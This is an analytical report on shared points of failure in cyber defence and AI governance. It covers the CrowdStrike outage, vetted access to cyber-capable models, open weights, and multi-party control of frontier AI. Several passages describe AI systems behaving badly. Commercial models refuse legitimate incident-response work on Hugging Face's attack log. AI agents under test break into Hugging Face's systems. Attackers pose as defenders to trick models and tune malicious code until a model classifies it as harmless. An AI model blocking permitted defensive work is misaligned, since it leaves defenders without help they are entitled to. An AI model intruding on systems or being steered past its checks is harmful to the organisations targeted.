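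The number of people who could refuse is also likely to fall. Any of a laboratory's several thousand employees might resign or call a journalist. If the laboratory replaces most of them with its own models, whoever seizes it will need to persuade only a few people, whether the public or a billionaire owns it.

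## The CrowdStrike outage and shared software among defenders

Ten private laboratories give a president ten groups of people who could refuse him, but separate ownership does not protect them from a flaw in something they all use. On 19 July 2024, a faulty file from the American company CrowdStrike crashed computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and government agencies around the world within about an hour and a half. All of them were running CrowdStrike's security software, and no attacker was involved.

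### How one file crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, monitors a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that security companies put software there because it can monitor every program that starts and every file that changes, and can load before malicious programs do. It is also harder for intruders to disable, even if they have administrator rights. But a crash in the kernel stops the whole computer, whereas Windows can close an ordinary program that crashes and keep running.

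According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company updated Falcon in two ways. It released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, it sent small files that Falcon used to recognise new kinds of attack. These files went to all customers at once, so a customer who had stayed a version behind could still receive a faulty file immediately.

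CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a feature added in February 2024. The feature's definition listed 21 values for Falcon to check, but the program supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's tests missed the mismatch because the test files accepted anything in the 21st place, so Falcon never tried to read it. The files CrowdStrike released in March and April worked for the same reason. On 19 July, a new file required a particular value in the 21st place. CrowdStrike's automatic checker approved the file because it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values. Falcon then tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. None of the tests, the checker or the earlier releases could reveal the mistake, although they looked like separate safeguards.

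CrowdStrike sent the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Withdrawing it protected computers that connected afterwards, but Falcon had already saved the file on the others and loaded it each time they started. A computer that crashes while starting usually does so before it can download a correction. More than 8 million computers entered reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

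To repair a computer, staff just had to start it in safe mode, which loads only essential software, and delete the file. But they had to do this by hand on each computer unless they could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. Computers with encrypted disks often required a recovery key as well.

According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of the Windows computers running Falcon were online by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July. Those percentages include computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers that had been repaired was lower.

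Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was far greater than that share suggests because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. The insurer Parametrix put the Fortune 500's direct losses at $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) gives the same figure and cites worldwide estimates of up to $10 billion. The $10 billion figure is about the same as the estimate for NotPetya, though both worldwide totals are rough.

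### "CyberInsecurity" and the danger of monoculture

Two decades earlier, seven security specialists had warned about shared software in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), when Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States. They argued that a society can spend enough to protect a few unique and essential computers, such as those that control air traffic, but not millions of ordinary ones. If these all have the same flaw, a malicious program can spread from one to the next without adapting. Spare computers help when machines break down at random, but they are useless if the same attack can reach them too.

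Geer and his colleagues therefore proposed that no operating system run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government. They also wanted Microsoft to publish the technical details competitors needed to make compatible products. The trade association that published their paper had campaigned against Microsoft during its antitrust trial, but it said Geer's group had reached its conclusions independently. Geer lost his job at the security consultancy @Stake after the paper appeared, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

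WannaCry, which spread between Windows computers through a single flaw, fits their warning better than the CrowdStrike outage does. In July 2024 CrowdStrike itself delivered the file to each computer, and no computer infected another. The 50% limit would not have helped, because Falcon ran on only a small share of the world's computers. It could do so much damage because of what those computers were used for. But Macs and Linux computers running Falcon kept working, so a customer who used several operating systems could still use part of its equipment.

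### The case for sharing

Dave Aucsmith, who worked on security at Microsoft, replied to Geer in *Monoculture*, a 2003 exchange in the magazine IEEE Security & Privacy. He argued that companies standardise because it makes computers cheaper to buy, run and maintain. A company with several operating systems may have to write its own programs several times. He pointed out that airlines do not fly as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design fault grounds one type.

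Shared products also have security advantages. When thousands of customers use the same product, one of them is likely to run into a fault early, and the maker can then fix it for everyone. A security company that sees a new attack on one customer can protect the rest within minutes, which is why CrowdStrike sent its files to everyone at once. Using more systems also means more patching, and before WannaCry many NHS trusts had not managed to keep even Windows patched.

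Variety in software can make a failure more likely if each organisationoperates only when all of its systems work. Suppose Windows and Linux each have an independent 2% yearly chance of a failure that stops every computer using them. If all the hospitals in a region use Windows, there is a 2% chance of losing them all. If half switch to Linux, that chance falls to 0.04%. But if every hospital runs its pharmacy on Windows and its laboratory on Linux, and needs both to admit patients, either failure closes all of them, and the chance rises to almost 4%. Variety therefore helps most when it is between organisations that can work without each other.

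Aucsmith's calculation covers only a single company's costs, so it leaves out most of that benefit. A hospital that chooses a less popular product pays the extra cost itself, but much of the benefit goes to its neighbours' patients, who can go there when their own hospitals close. Each hospital may sensibly choose the most popular product, and the region ends up depending on it. This is a good reason for a government or health service to pay for some variety among hospitals, but not to require it inside every hospital.

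Aucsmith also said that defensive software, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, was already diverse. He was partly right, since most Windows computers in 2024 used security products other than CrowdStrike's and kept working. But the CrowdStrike product that failed was the kind of defensive software he had described as diverse.

### Whether different software fails differently

Counts of known flaws support Geer's case. *Improving ICS Cyber Resilience through Optimal Diversification of Network Resources* (2018) measures how many of the flaws published between 1999 and 2016 were shared by each pair of nine operating systems. Windows 7 and Mac OS X 10.5 shared 8.1% of their flaws, which was unusually high for products from different makers. Ubuntu 14.04 and Debian 8.0, two versions of Linux, shared 20.8%. Ubuntu's developers build it largely from Debian's code, so products with different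 brands can still contain much of the same software.

*The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) describes a study of 6,000 software flaws published in 2007. The study concluded that the natural variety among ready-made programs helps in building systems that withstand attacks. But even one shared flaw could cause two systems to fail together.

Having different authors write a program gives less protection when they all work from the same instructions. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment using AI systems that write programs. They combined five systems with 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent.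 Many made the same geometric mistake of drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, which is not always the same circle.

Writing programs in different languages did little to keep them from failing on the same cases. Ron and his colleagues compared 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, and in 81 pairs both programs failed on exactly the same cases. Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed in 387 cases per million on average, and a vote among three failed in 131. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and voting easily corrects for one such program. It often failed to correct mistakes that several programs shared.

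Windows and Mac OS X may share fewer flaws than these programs do because they did not start from a common specification. Hospitals that buy from different companies may still lose some of that variety if those companies all rely on the same few AI models.

### Outages at Amazon and Cloudflare, and the XZ Utils backdoor

Organisations with different security products may still use the same cloud provider. In October 2025 a fault in the system that manages internet addresses for DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, caused a 15-hour outage that affected more than 60 countries, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). The fault was in one region, Northern Virginia, but many other Amazon services depended on the database there.

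In November 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, had a failure much like CrowdStrike's. A file used to detect automated visitors grew too large, spread across the company's network within minutes, and crashed the software that read it. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) observes that the systems that failed in both incidents were meant to protect computers.

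Amazon's and Cloudflare's engineers could repair their own servers, so most customers only had to wait, and service returned in hours. CrowdStrike's customers had to repair millions of computers in offices, airports and hospitals. Central control made recovery easier in the cloud outages, which counts against distributed defence.

The XZ Utils case is more favourable to them. XZ Utils is a free compression program included in most versions of Linux. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test computer took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a backdoor, hidden code that could have given an attacker control of many servers. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years gaining the trust of the volunteer who maintained the program.

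Freund could read the code and raise the alarm without anyone's permission, and he did so before the backdoor reached the standard editions of the main Linux systems. But it was only by luck that someone so curious was using that computer. A central body could help without controlling anything, by paying people to maintain and inspect the small programs that so many others depend on.

### A test of independence

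Geer and his colleagues judged a monoculture by "what remains operational" when it fails. Defenders can make this a practical test:

1. Each organisation lists the suppliers it cannot work without, everyone who can change its software through an update, the identity services that let its staff sign in, and its cloud providers.
2. It asks those suppliers what they depend on in turn.
3. Planners cross out one name at a time and count the organisations that could still do their essential work.

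For example, ten hospitals might have these results:

| What fails | Hospitals that depend on it | Hospitals still admitting patients |
|---|---|---|
| The most popular security product | 6 | 4 |
| The largest cloud provider | 7 | 3 |
| The most popular identity service | 9 | 1 |

These hospitals have ten owners, but if one identity service failed, only one hospital would stay open. Moving two of them to another security product would not change that. Planners should also check whether the hospitals still open would have enough beds, and whether staff could work on paper for a day. In the beta-factor model, which separates shared failures from independent ones, each widely used product on the list is a source of shared failures.

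The test should cover more than technical faults. *How to build a sovereign network?* (2025) defines a manufacturer failure as losing all of one maker's components at once, whether through a design flaw, a political ban or the loss of the maker's own supplier. By that definition, the June 2026 order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline was a manufacturer failure for everyone who relied on it.

Suppliers may be unable or unwilling to name all of their own suppliers. According to *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026), modern clouds consist of many services that depend on one another, and engineers may have to trace a chain of them to find the cause of an outage. A list of suppliers is therefore only a starting point, and a hospital learns more by switching off its identity service for an hour, at a safe time, and seeing what stops working.

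### Changes since 2024

CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch, hired two outside companies to review its code, and now releases its attack-recognition files in stages. Customers can also decide when and where to install them. If CrowdStrike had sent the July file to 1% of the computers that crashed and then stopped, the file would have disabled 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. But with staged release, the other 99% wait longer for protection when an attack is already spreading. CrowdStrike may still have to pay for the outage, since a Georgia court ruled in May 2025 that Delta Air Lines' negligence suit could proceed.

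Microsoft met security companies in September 2024 to discuss safer updates. Companies in its security vendor programme now commit to testing their incident response, according to CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*. Microsoft also wants them to keep only a small part of their software in the kernel and to read new files outside it, where a crash would do less harm. CrowdStrike answered that Windows needs significant work before a strong security product could work without a kernel driver. Microsoft sells a competing product, so its rivals have reason to watch the rules it sets. At the September meeting, Microsoft and the security companies agreed that customers benefit from a choice of security products, according to Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024).

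In 2025 Microsoft added a recovery feature to Windows 11 that lets a computer connect to the internet and download a repair when it cannot start. The feature could have saved CrowdStrike's customers from repairing many machines in person. It also gives Microsoft another way to change software on many computers at once, so it should be counted as an update channel.

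## Who supplies the AI models that defenders use

Ten hospitals with different owners and security products may still depend on the same AI model to check their software. Only a few companies make models that are very good at finding software flaws, and they decide which defenders may use the versions with the fewest safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new centre of power in the security industry. A defender can be left without such a model if the supplier goes offline, rejects its application or refuses a request during an emergency. Using several suppliers helps only if their models do not all fail in the same way.

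### Who was admitted to Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it had no safeguards reliable enough to keep criminals from misusing it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for use of the model.

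Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others use, so a restricted model can also protect people who cannot use it. For example, a repair to Linux protects a hospital that runs Linux but has no access to Mythos. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of these new members could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also gained access.

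That left out nearly everyone who uses software without supplying it to others. A safer version of Linux does not correct a mistake in a hospital's own booking system. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools, and the programme's 200 members were at most one in a thousand of them. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying the company for access. Security firms outside the programme had to compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which had been members from the start.

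On 6 October, Anthropic greatly widened admission to its Cyber Verification Program by expanding it to three tiers. Individual researchers on a paid plan can now apply for the lowest, Defense Access, by proving their identity and describing their work. Red Team Access is for organisations that test defences by attacking them with permission, and allows up to 75 users. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and allows up to 25. The US government helps to review every application for this top tier, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). A foreign grid operator may therefore need the US government's goodwill to test its own equipment. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

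### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By 22 May, Anthropic and its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic's progress report of that date, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives the example of Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

Repairs to open-source software have been much slower. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. The share of real flaws patched may be higher, because more than 3,000 of the reports were not independently checked before they were sent, and some may be mistaken. Volunteers maintain many of these projects, and several had asked Anthropic to slow down. A patch also protects only those who install it, and WannaCry hit hospitals that had not installed an available patch.

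Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's severity ratings with those of the software's maintainers about five months after Glasswing's launch. Of the flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The total number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of how much danger Glasswing has removed. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but he took both sets of ratings from Anthropic's own records.

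The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since a description of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but outsiders therefore cannot yet check most of its claims. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos as with Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that Mythos is a real improvement, although the Opus search covered an earlier version of Firefox and the two searches may have involved different amounts of effort.

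If Schneier is right, defenders depend on Anthropic less than the demand for access implies. Even Anthropic says that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. In three weeks, its business customers used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this was fast mainly because the companies were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. For many organisations, a good public model and enough staff to act on its findings would probably be more useful than a place in Glasswing.

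### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI also vets defenders before giving them models with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (10 August 2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen requests to general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber.

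The second level exists because a model can refuse a request even when no filter blocks it. In OpenAI's own test of requests about advanced attack techniques, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the filters and 2.0% without them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. Testers who have to imitate a skilled attacker need help with such techniques, though most defenders do not.

Both companies face the problem that Narayanan and Kapoor described with phishing emails, which is that a harmful request can look the same as a harmless one. Soni and Singh report that attackers have tricked models by pretending to do defensive work, which makes AI companies reluctant to relax their safeguards. Trusted access deals with this by checking who is asking, but it does little for a defender who has not applied before an attack begins.

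OpenAI's programme has reached more organisations than Glasswing did. It had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces by 3 September, according to *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (OpenAI, 2026). The company also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with priority for water and electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks and others with little money for security. It aims for them to use the subsidised access within six months. This answers the objection that only large companies get the best tools, but a water utility that builds its defences around a subsidised model may find it hard to stop using that model when the subsidy ends.

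More than 35 security products and services now use OpenAI's Daybreak models. Two neighbouring hospitals could buy different products from this group without realising that both depend on OpenAI. The list of suppliers that planners test should therefore include the provider of the AI models behind each product.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 its security team found that an intruder had spent a weekend in its systems and reached some internal data and credentials. AI software that sorts security alerts had helped the team notice. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a group of AI agents it had been testing.

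When Hugging Face began investigating an attack, it had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI models to work out what had happened. Its staff first sent the material to leading commercial models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the suppliers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. The disclosure adds that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy".

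The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. The team reconstructed the attack in hours, when it would normally expect the work to take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log within the company. Hugging Face reported no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models on its site. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme.

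This is good evidence for the decentralist view, because Hugging Face could act without anyone's permission. Anthropic now aims to answer applications for Defense Access within two days, a fast review that would still be slow in an emergency. The defenders managed with a model that anyone could download, even though the intruding agents included a model more capable than any OpenAI had released. Reading a log is easier than breaking into a company, so a weaker model may often be enough for this part of the work.

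Hugging Face wrote that its experience was no argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advised defenders to test a model they can run themselves before they need it. But Hugging Face is an AI company with its own powerful computers and staff who know how to use them. A rural hospital would probably have to hire someone else to run the model, or share one with other hospitals, and would then depend on whoever ran it.

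On 3 September Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and promised to keep the site open and not to require developers to use its chips (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) interprets the purchase as an attempt to increase Nvidia's control over the software and tools that AI developers need. Defenders who have already downloaded a model would keep it even if Nvidia broke its promise. But many get their models from this one site, and Nvidia needs export licences from the US government. An administration that wanted a particular model removed could therefore pressure Nvidia.

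### The argument over open weights

Hugging Face's investigation gives supporters of open-weight models a strong example. In July more than 70 companies signed a letter supporting such models. That month David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He also argued that American models should not refuse security work that Chinese models accept. If they refuse it, some American defenders will use Chinese models, as Hugging Face did.

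An open-weight model also removes one kind of single point of failure. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June to comply with a government order, its customers could not prevent it. Neither Z.ai nor any government can switch off a copy of GLM-5.2 on a defender's own computer.

The same independence protects attackers, who can retrain an open-weight model to drop its refusals. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 Hugging Face repositories and found a growing number of models altered this way. Anthropic argued in May that releasing a model as capable as Mythos without strong safeguards could soon let almost anyone attack flawed software cheaply. Anthropic has a commercial reason to argue this, because it would lose customers to such a model. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to support open weights, because people who run their own models need chips.

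Restricting access to a closed model helps defenders for only as long as open models lag behind it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, counting from its announcement in April, an open-weight model would match it between early August and early November 2026. Anthropic knew of patches for only one in eight of the open-source flaws it had reported by then. Mythos may have been too large an advance for the usual lag to apply, and Anthropic's open-source count excludes many flaws that its partners have fixed in their own products. Still, restricting access to Mythos has probably given defenders months of extra time rather than years.

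### Whether different models miss the same flaws

A defender could try to avoid depending on one supplier by having several models check the same code. This works well only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models on two sets of standard tests and a job-applicant screening task. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

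Models from the same company, or with the same design, were more likely to make the same mistakes. But the larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is a problem for defenders, who will naturally choose the most accurate models.

Suppose each of three models misses 10% of serious flaws. If their misses were independent, only 0.1% of serious flaws would get past all three. If half of each model's misses were common to all three, the beta-factor formula would put that figure at about 5%. Adding the second and third models would then halve the missed flaws instead of almost eliminating them.

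Multiple-choice tests are an imperfect guide to security work because they often include wrong answers meant to be tempting. Programming is closer to security work, and the AI-written programs that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus tested also shared many failures. A better test for defenders would give several models the same code with known flaws and count the flaws that every model missed.

Distillation may make the problem worse. If Z.ai trained its models on the answers of American models, as US agencies allege, a defender who uses a Z.ai model to check an American model's work may get some of the same mistakes from both.

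Shared blind spots do less harm when attackers use the same models as defenders, because the attackers' models will miss the same flaws. But an attacker can also exploit a shared blind spot by testing malicious code against a public model and changing it until the model classifies it as harmless. That code may then get past every defender who relies on that model, and perhaps some who use a similar one.

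Different models can also refuse the same requests. Hugging Face tried more than one commercial model, and their safeguards blocked the same kind of material. Another closed model with similar safeguards would probably have added little. GLM-5.2 worked because it ran without those safeguards on Hugging Face's own computers. A hospital group that can afford two models would therefore do better to choose one commercial model and one it can run itself than the two that score highest on the same test.

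## Proposals to divide control among several holders

Several researchers want to divide control of the most capable AI so that the failure of a single laboratory or government would not be disastrous. Similarly, a hospital group that uses two unrelated AI models can keep working when one fails. Dividing control usually makes capture and seizure less dangerous, but it can also give thieves more places to steal from or give more people the power to stop everyone's work.

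### One Western project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson asked whether the United States and its allies should merge their work on AGI. They compared how a single project and several projects would affect racing, concentration of power and information security.

A merger would end the race among Western companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. Regulation could also slow the race without a merger. Competition has some safety benefits, because companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips could give the United States a longer lead and time to pause before superintelligence. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying to slow the American one,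 for example by blockading Taiwan.

The clearest drawback of a single project is that it would concentrate power. It would have no rival able to check its work and no commercial need to sell its best models widely, and it would probably be closer to the government. Hadshar and Davidson consider remedies, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. But a government could reverse such a policy once the project was powerful, whereas a company with rivals has to sell its models to survive.

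A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government help with security. It would also be a more valuable target, and spies might attack it earlier, before its defences were ready. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would make the weights harder to steal but increase the motive to steal them, and they do not know which effect would be larger. They expect a merger to work better against weaker thieves than against China.

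They find it "very unclear" whether a merger would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. That guess assumes the US government could provide or require good security for several projects. Critics reply that overall security would fall to the level of the weakest project, and that each extra project adds people who might leak information or spy.

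The critics are right about any secret that all the projects share. But where the projects differ, a thief who robs the weakest one gets only that project's model, which may be well behind the best. Hadshar and Davidson also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) at under 10%. Someone who thought the risk was much higher could accept the rest of their analysis and still want a single project that was free to slow down.

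Keeping several projects limits the damage from seizure or from one disloyal chief executive, but it probably makes theft by criminals easier. Hadshar and Davidson describe two mixed designs. In one, a central project trains and tests the basic models but must share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. This spreads the benefits but leaves the most valuable weights in one place, where a thief or a president could take them. In the other, separate companies need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model, which brings back the risk that the companies will capture that body.

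### Bengio's network of laboratories

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio (2023) proposes a network of co-operating laboratories in many countries to build AI systems for defence, because he expects regulation to fail somewhere. His main concern is "rogue AI", which pursues harmful goals either because someone told it to or because its makers lost control of it.

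The laboratories would be independent non-profits funded mostly by a group of democratic governments. They would share discoveries with one another and keep the sensitive ones from everyone else. An umbrella organisation would co-ordinate the work and set common safety standards. The laboratories' rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance.

Sharing breakthroughs among the laboratories is meant to be the main safeguard. If one laboratory lost control of an AI system, the others could use systems at least as capable against it. If one of the democracies collapsed, its new rulers would inherit a strong laboratory but not a monopoly. By contrast, a company that kept a breakthrough to itself could be far ahead of everyone else when something went wrong.

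The same sharing makes theft more likely. If five laboratories hold the same research and each has an independent 2% yearly risk of having it stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 10%. An insider at any of the five could pass on the work of all of them. Khan, for example, took the European centrifuge partners' shared design from a Dutch subcontractor.

If the five laboratories share a training method with a hidden flaw, their defensive systems may fail together, as the student programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Bengio values independent approaches as well as shared progress, but nobody has shown how much laboratories can share and still fail separately. Defenders as capable as the attacker may still fail, because an engineered virus could spread before a vaccine was ready.

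Non-profit status would remove pressure from investors, making one kind of capture less likely. Governments would still provide most of the money, and Bengio accepts that they might try to use the AI for military or political advantage. He hopes they would rule this out together, since each would have reason to watch the others.

### Intelsat and a project with nine founders

Forethought has also designed a single international project in which several governments would have to agree on important decisions. It based the design on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run a global communications satellite system.

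According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes in Intelsat, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions also needed 12.5% from other members. For some, including budgets and launches, this fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so with their support the United States could eventually overcome European opposition.

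Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969. Most of its decisions were unanimous, so there is little evidence that its voting rules could have restrained an American government determined to get its way.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to AI. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the project's rules. Investors could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project.

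The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major ones, such as releasing a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The second condition matters because the United States could end up with more than two thirds of the votes. If companies bought all of the 23% and officials left those non-voting shares out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the 77 remaining shares, or 67.5%. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions, including changes to the treaty itself. Under that wording, the United States might be able to amend the treaty alone.

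Each founder would keep part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Shamir's secret sharing can enforce this rule. The decryption key is the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each founder knows one other point on the curve. If the curve is a polynomial of degree five, six points are enough to reconstruct it, but five leave every possible key equally likely.

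This protects a stored copy well, but a data centre has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a partial remedy: a tamper-proof enclosure and an extra processor on each AI chip would keep the weights encrypted whenever they left the chip. But Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a thief might need to defeat only one such device to extract a powerful model.

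The leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches in the data centres, in case the United States tried to seize the centres. If each leader could act alone and had a 2% yearly chance of misusing the switch or losing control of it, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be about 17% a year. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept the switches. Alternatively, each founder could own a share of the chips and be able to destroy only that share, so one hacked or reckless government could do much less damage.

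The design would make it harder for one government to seize the project and for one insider to misuse a stored model. It would do less against theft, because people and buildings in more countries would need protection. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading. The monopoly would also leave no rival laboratory to notice if companies captured the project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) adds that a successful global project could become powerful relative to any single member state.

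### Signatures for AI chips

Buterin's proposal in *d/acc* would divide control over computing power and leave the models with whoever made them. Large AI machines would contain a trusted chip that let them run only if three international bodies provided signatures every week. At least one of the three would have no military ties. Consumer computers would be exempt.

The signatures would not name any particular machine, so every data centre could use the same ones, and the three bodies could not switch off one company while sparing its rival. They might still try to send the signatures secretly to a favoured army during a shutdown. To prevent this, Buterin suggests that the machines could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that anyone can copy.

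Buterin wants to rule out selective treatment because he considers militaries the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI, and expects any government that passes a safety law to exempt its own military. With these chips in place, a government could not use the signatures to single out one company, though it could still do so by letter. Anthropic was singled out by a government order in June 2026.

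The drawback is that the bodies could not stop one dangerous training run without also stopping the models that hospitals use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a more precise tool, a licence that would expire and cover only certain kinds of computation. But whoever issued these licences could again choose whom to favour. Aarne and Petrie also note that a bloc of countries that built the licensing mechanism might hide a flaw in it that could be used to restrict another bloc's chips.

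Weekly signatures would not prevent the theft of model weights, because in a normal week the thief's machines would run like everyone else's. The signatures would make a captured or seized signing body less useful to anyone seeking an advantage, since whoever controlled it could not favour their allies. But a state could also seize the machines and try to remove the trusted chips.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that there may be no inspector that all countries would trust to look deeply into their AI programmes, which is part of the appeal of hardware. But countries would still have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each make a security processor for the same device, and the device would lock if the processors disagreed. Both blocs would also have to trust the enclosure around the processors, and physical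 protection is harder to verify than software.

Inspectors could take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one tampered device if there were 1,000 of them, but only a 1% chance if there were ten. Sampling would therefore probably miss someone who needed only a few chips to run a stolen model.

### What happens when all three must agree

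Suppose that three bodies must all approve an action, and that each has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. The chance that all three are corrupt, and can therefore approve an action without an honest body, is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If each body is also unavailable 10% of the time, independently of the others, all three are available only 0.9³ of the time, or 72.9%, so the system cannot act 27.1% of the time.

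If any two approvals are enough, misuse requires at least two corrupt bodies. The probability is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The chance that at least two bodies are unavailable is the same.

| Approvals needed | Chance that corrupt bodies can approve alone | Share of time the system stops |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three of three | 0.1% | 27.1% |
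| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Requiring two of three bodies to agree, instead of all three, makes misuse 28 times as likely and cuts stoppages by about 90%. Adding two more bodies and requiring three of the five to agree makes both misuse and stoppages less likely than under two of three, provided the new bodies are as honest and reliable as the others.

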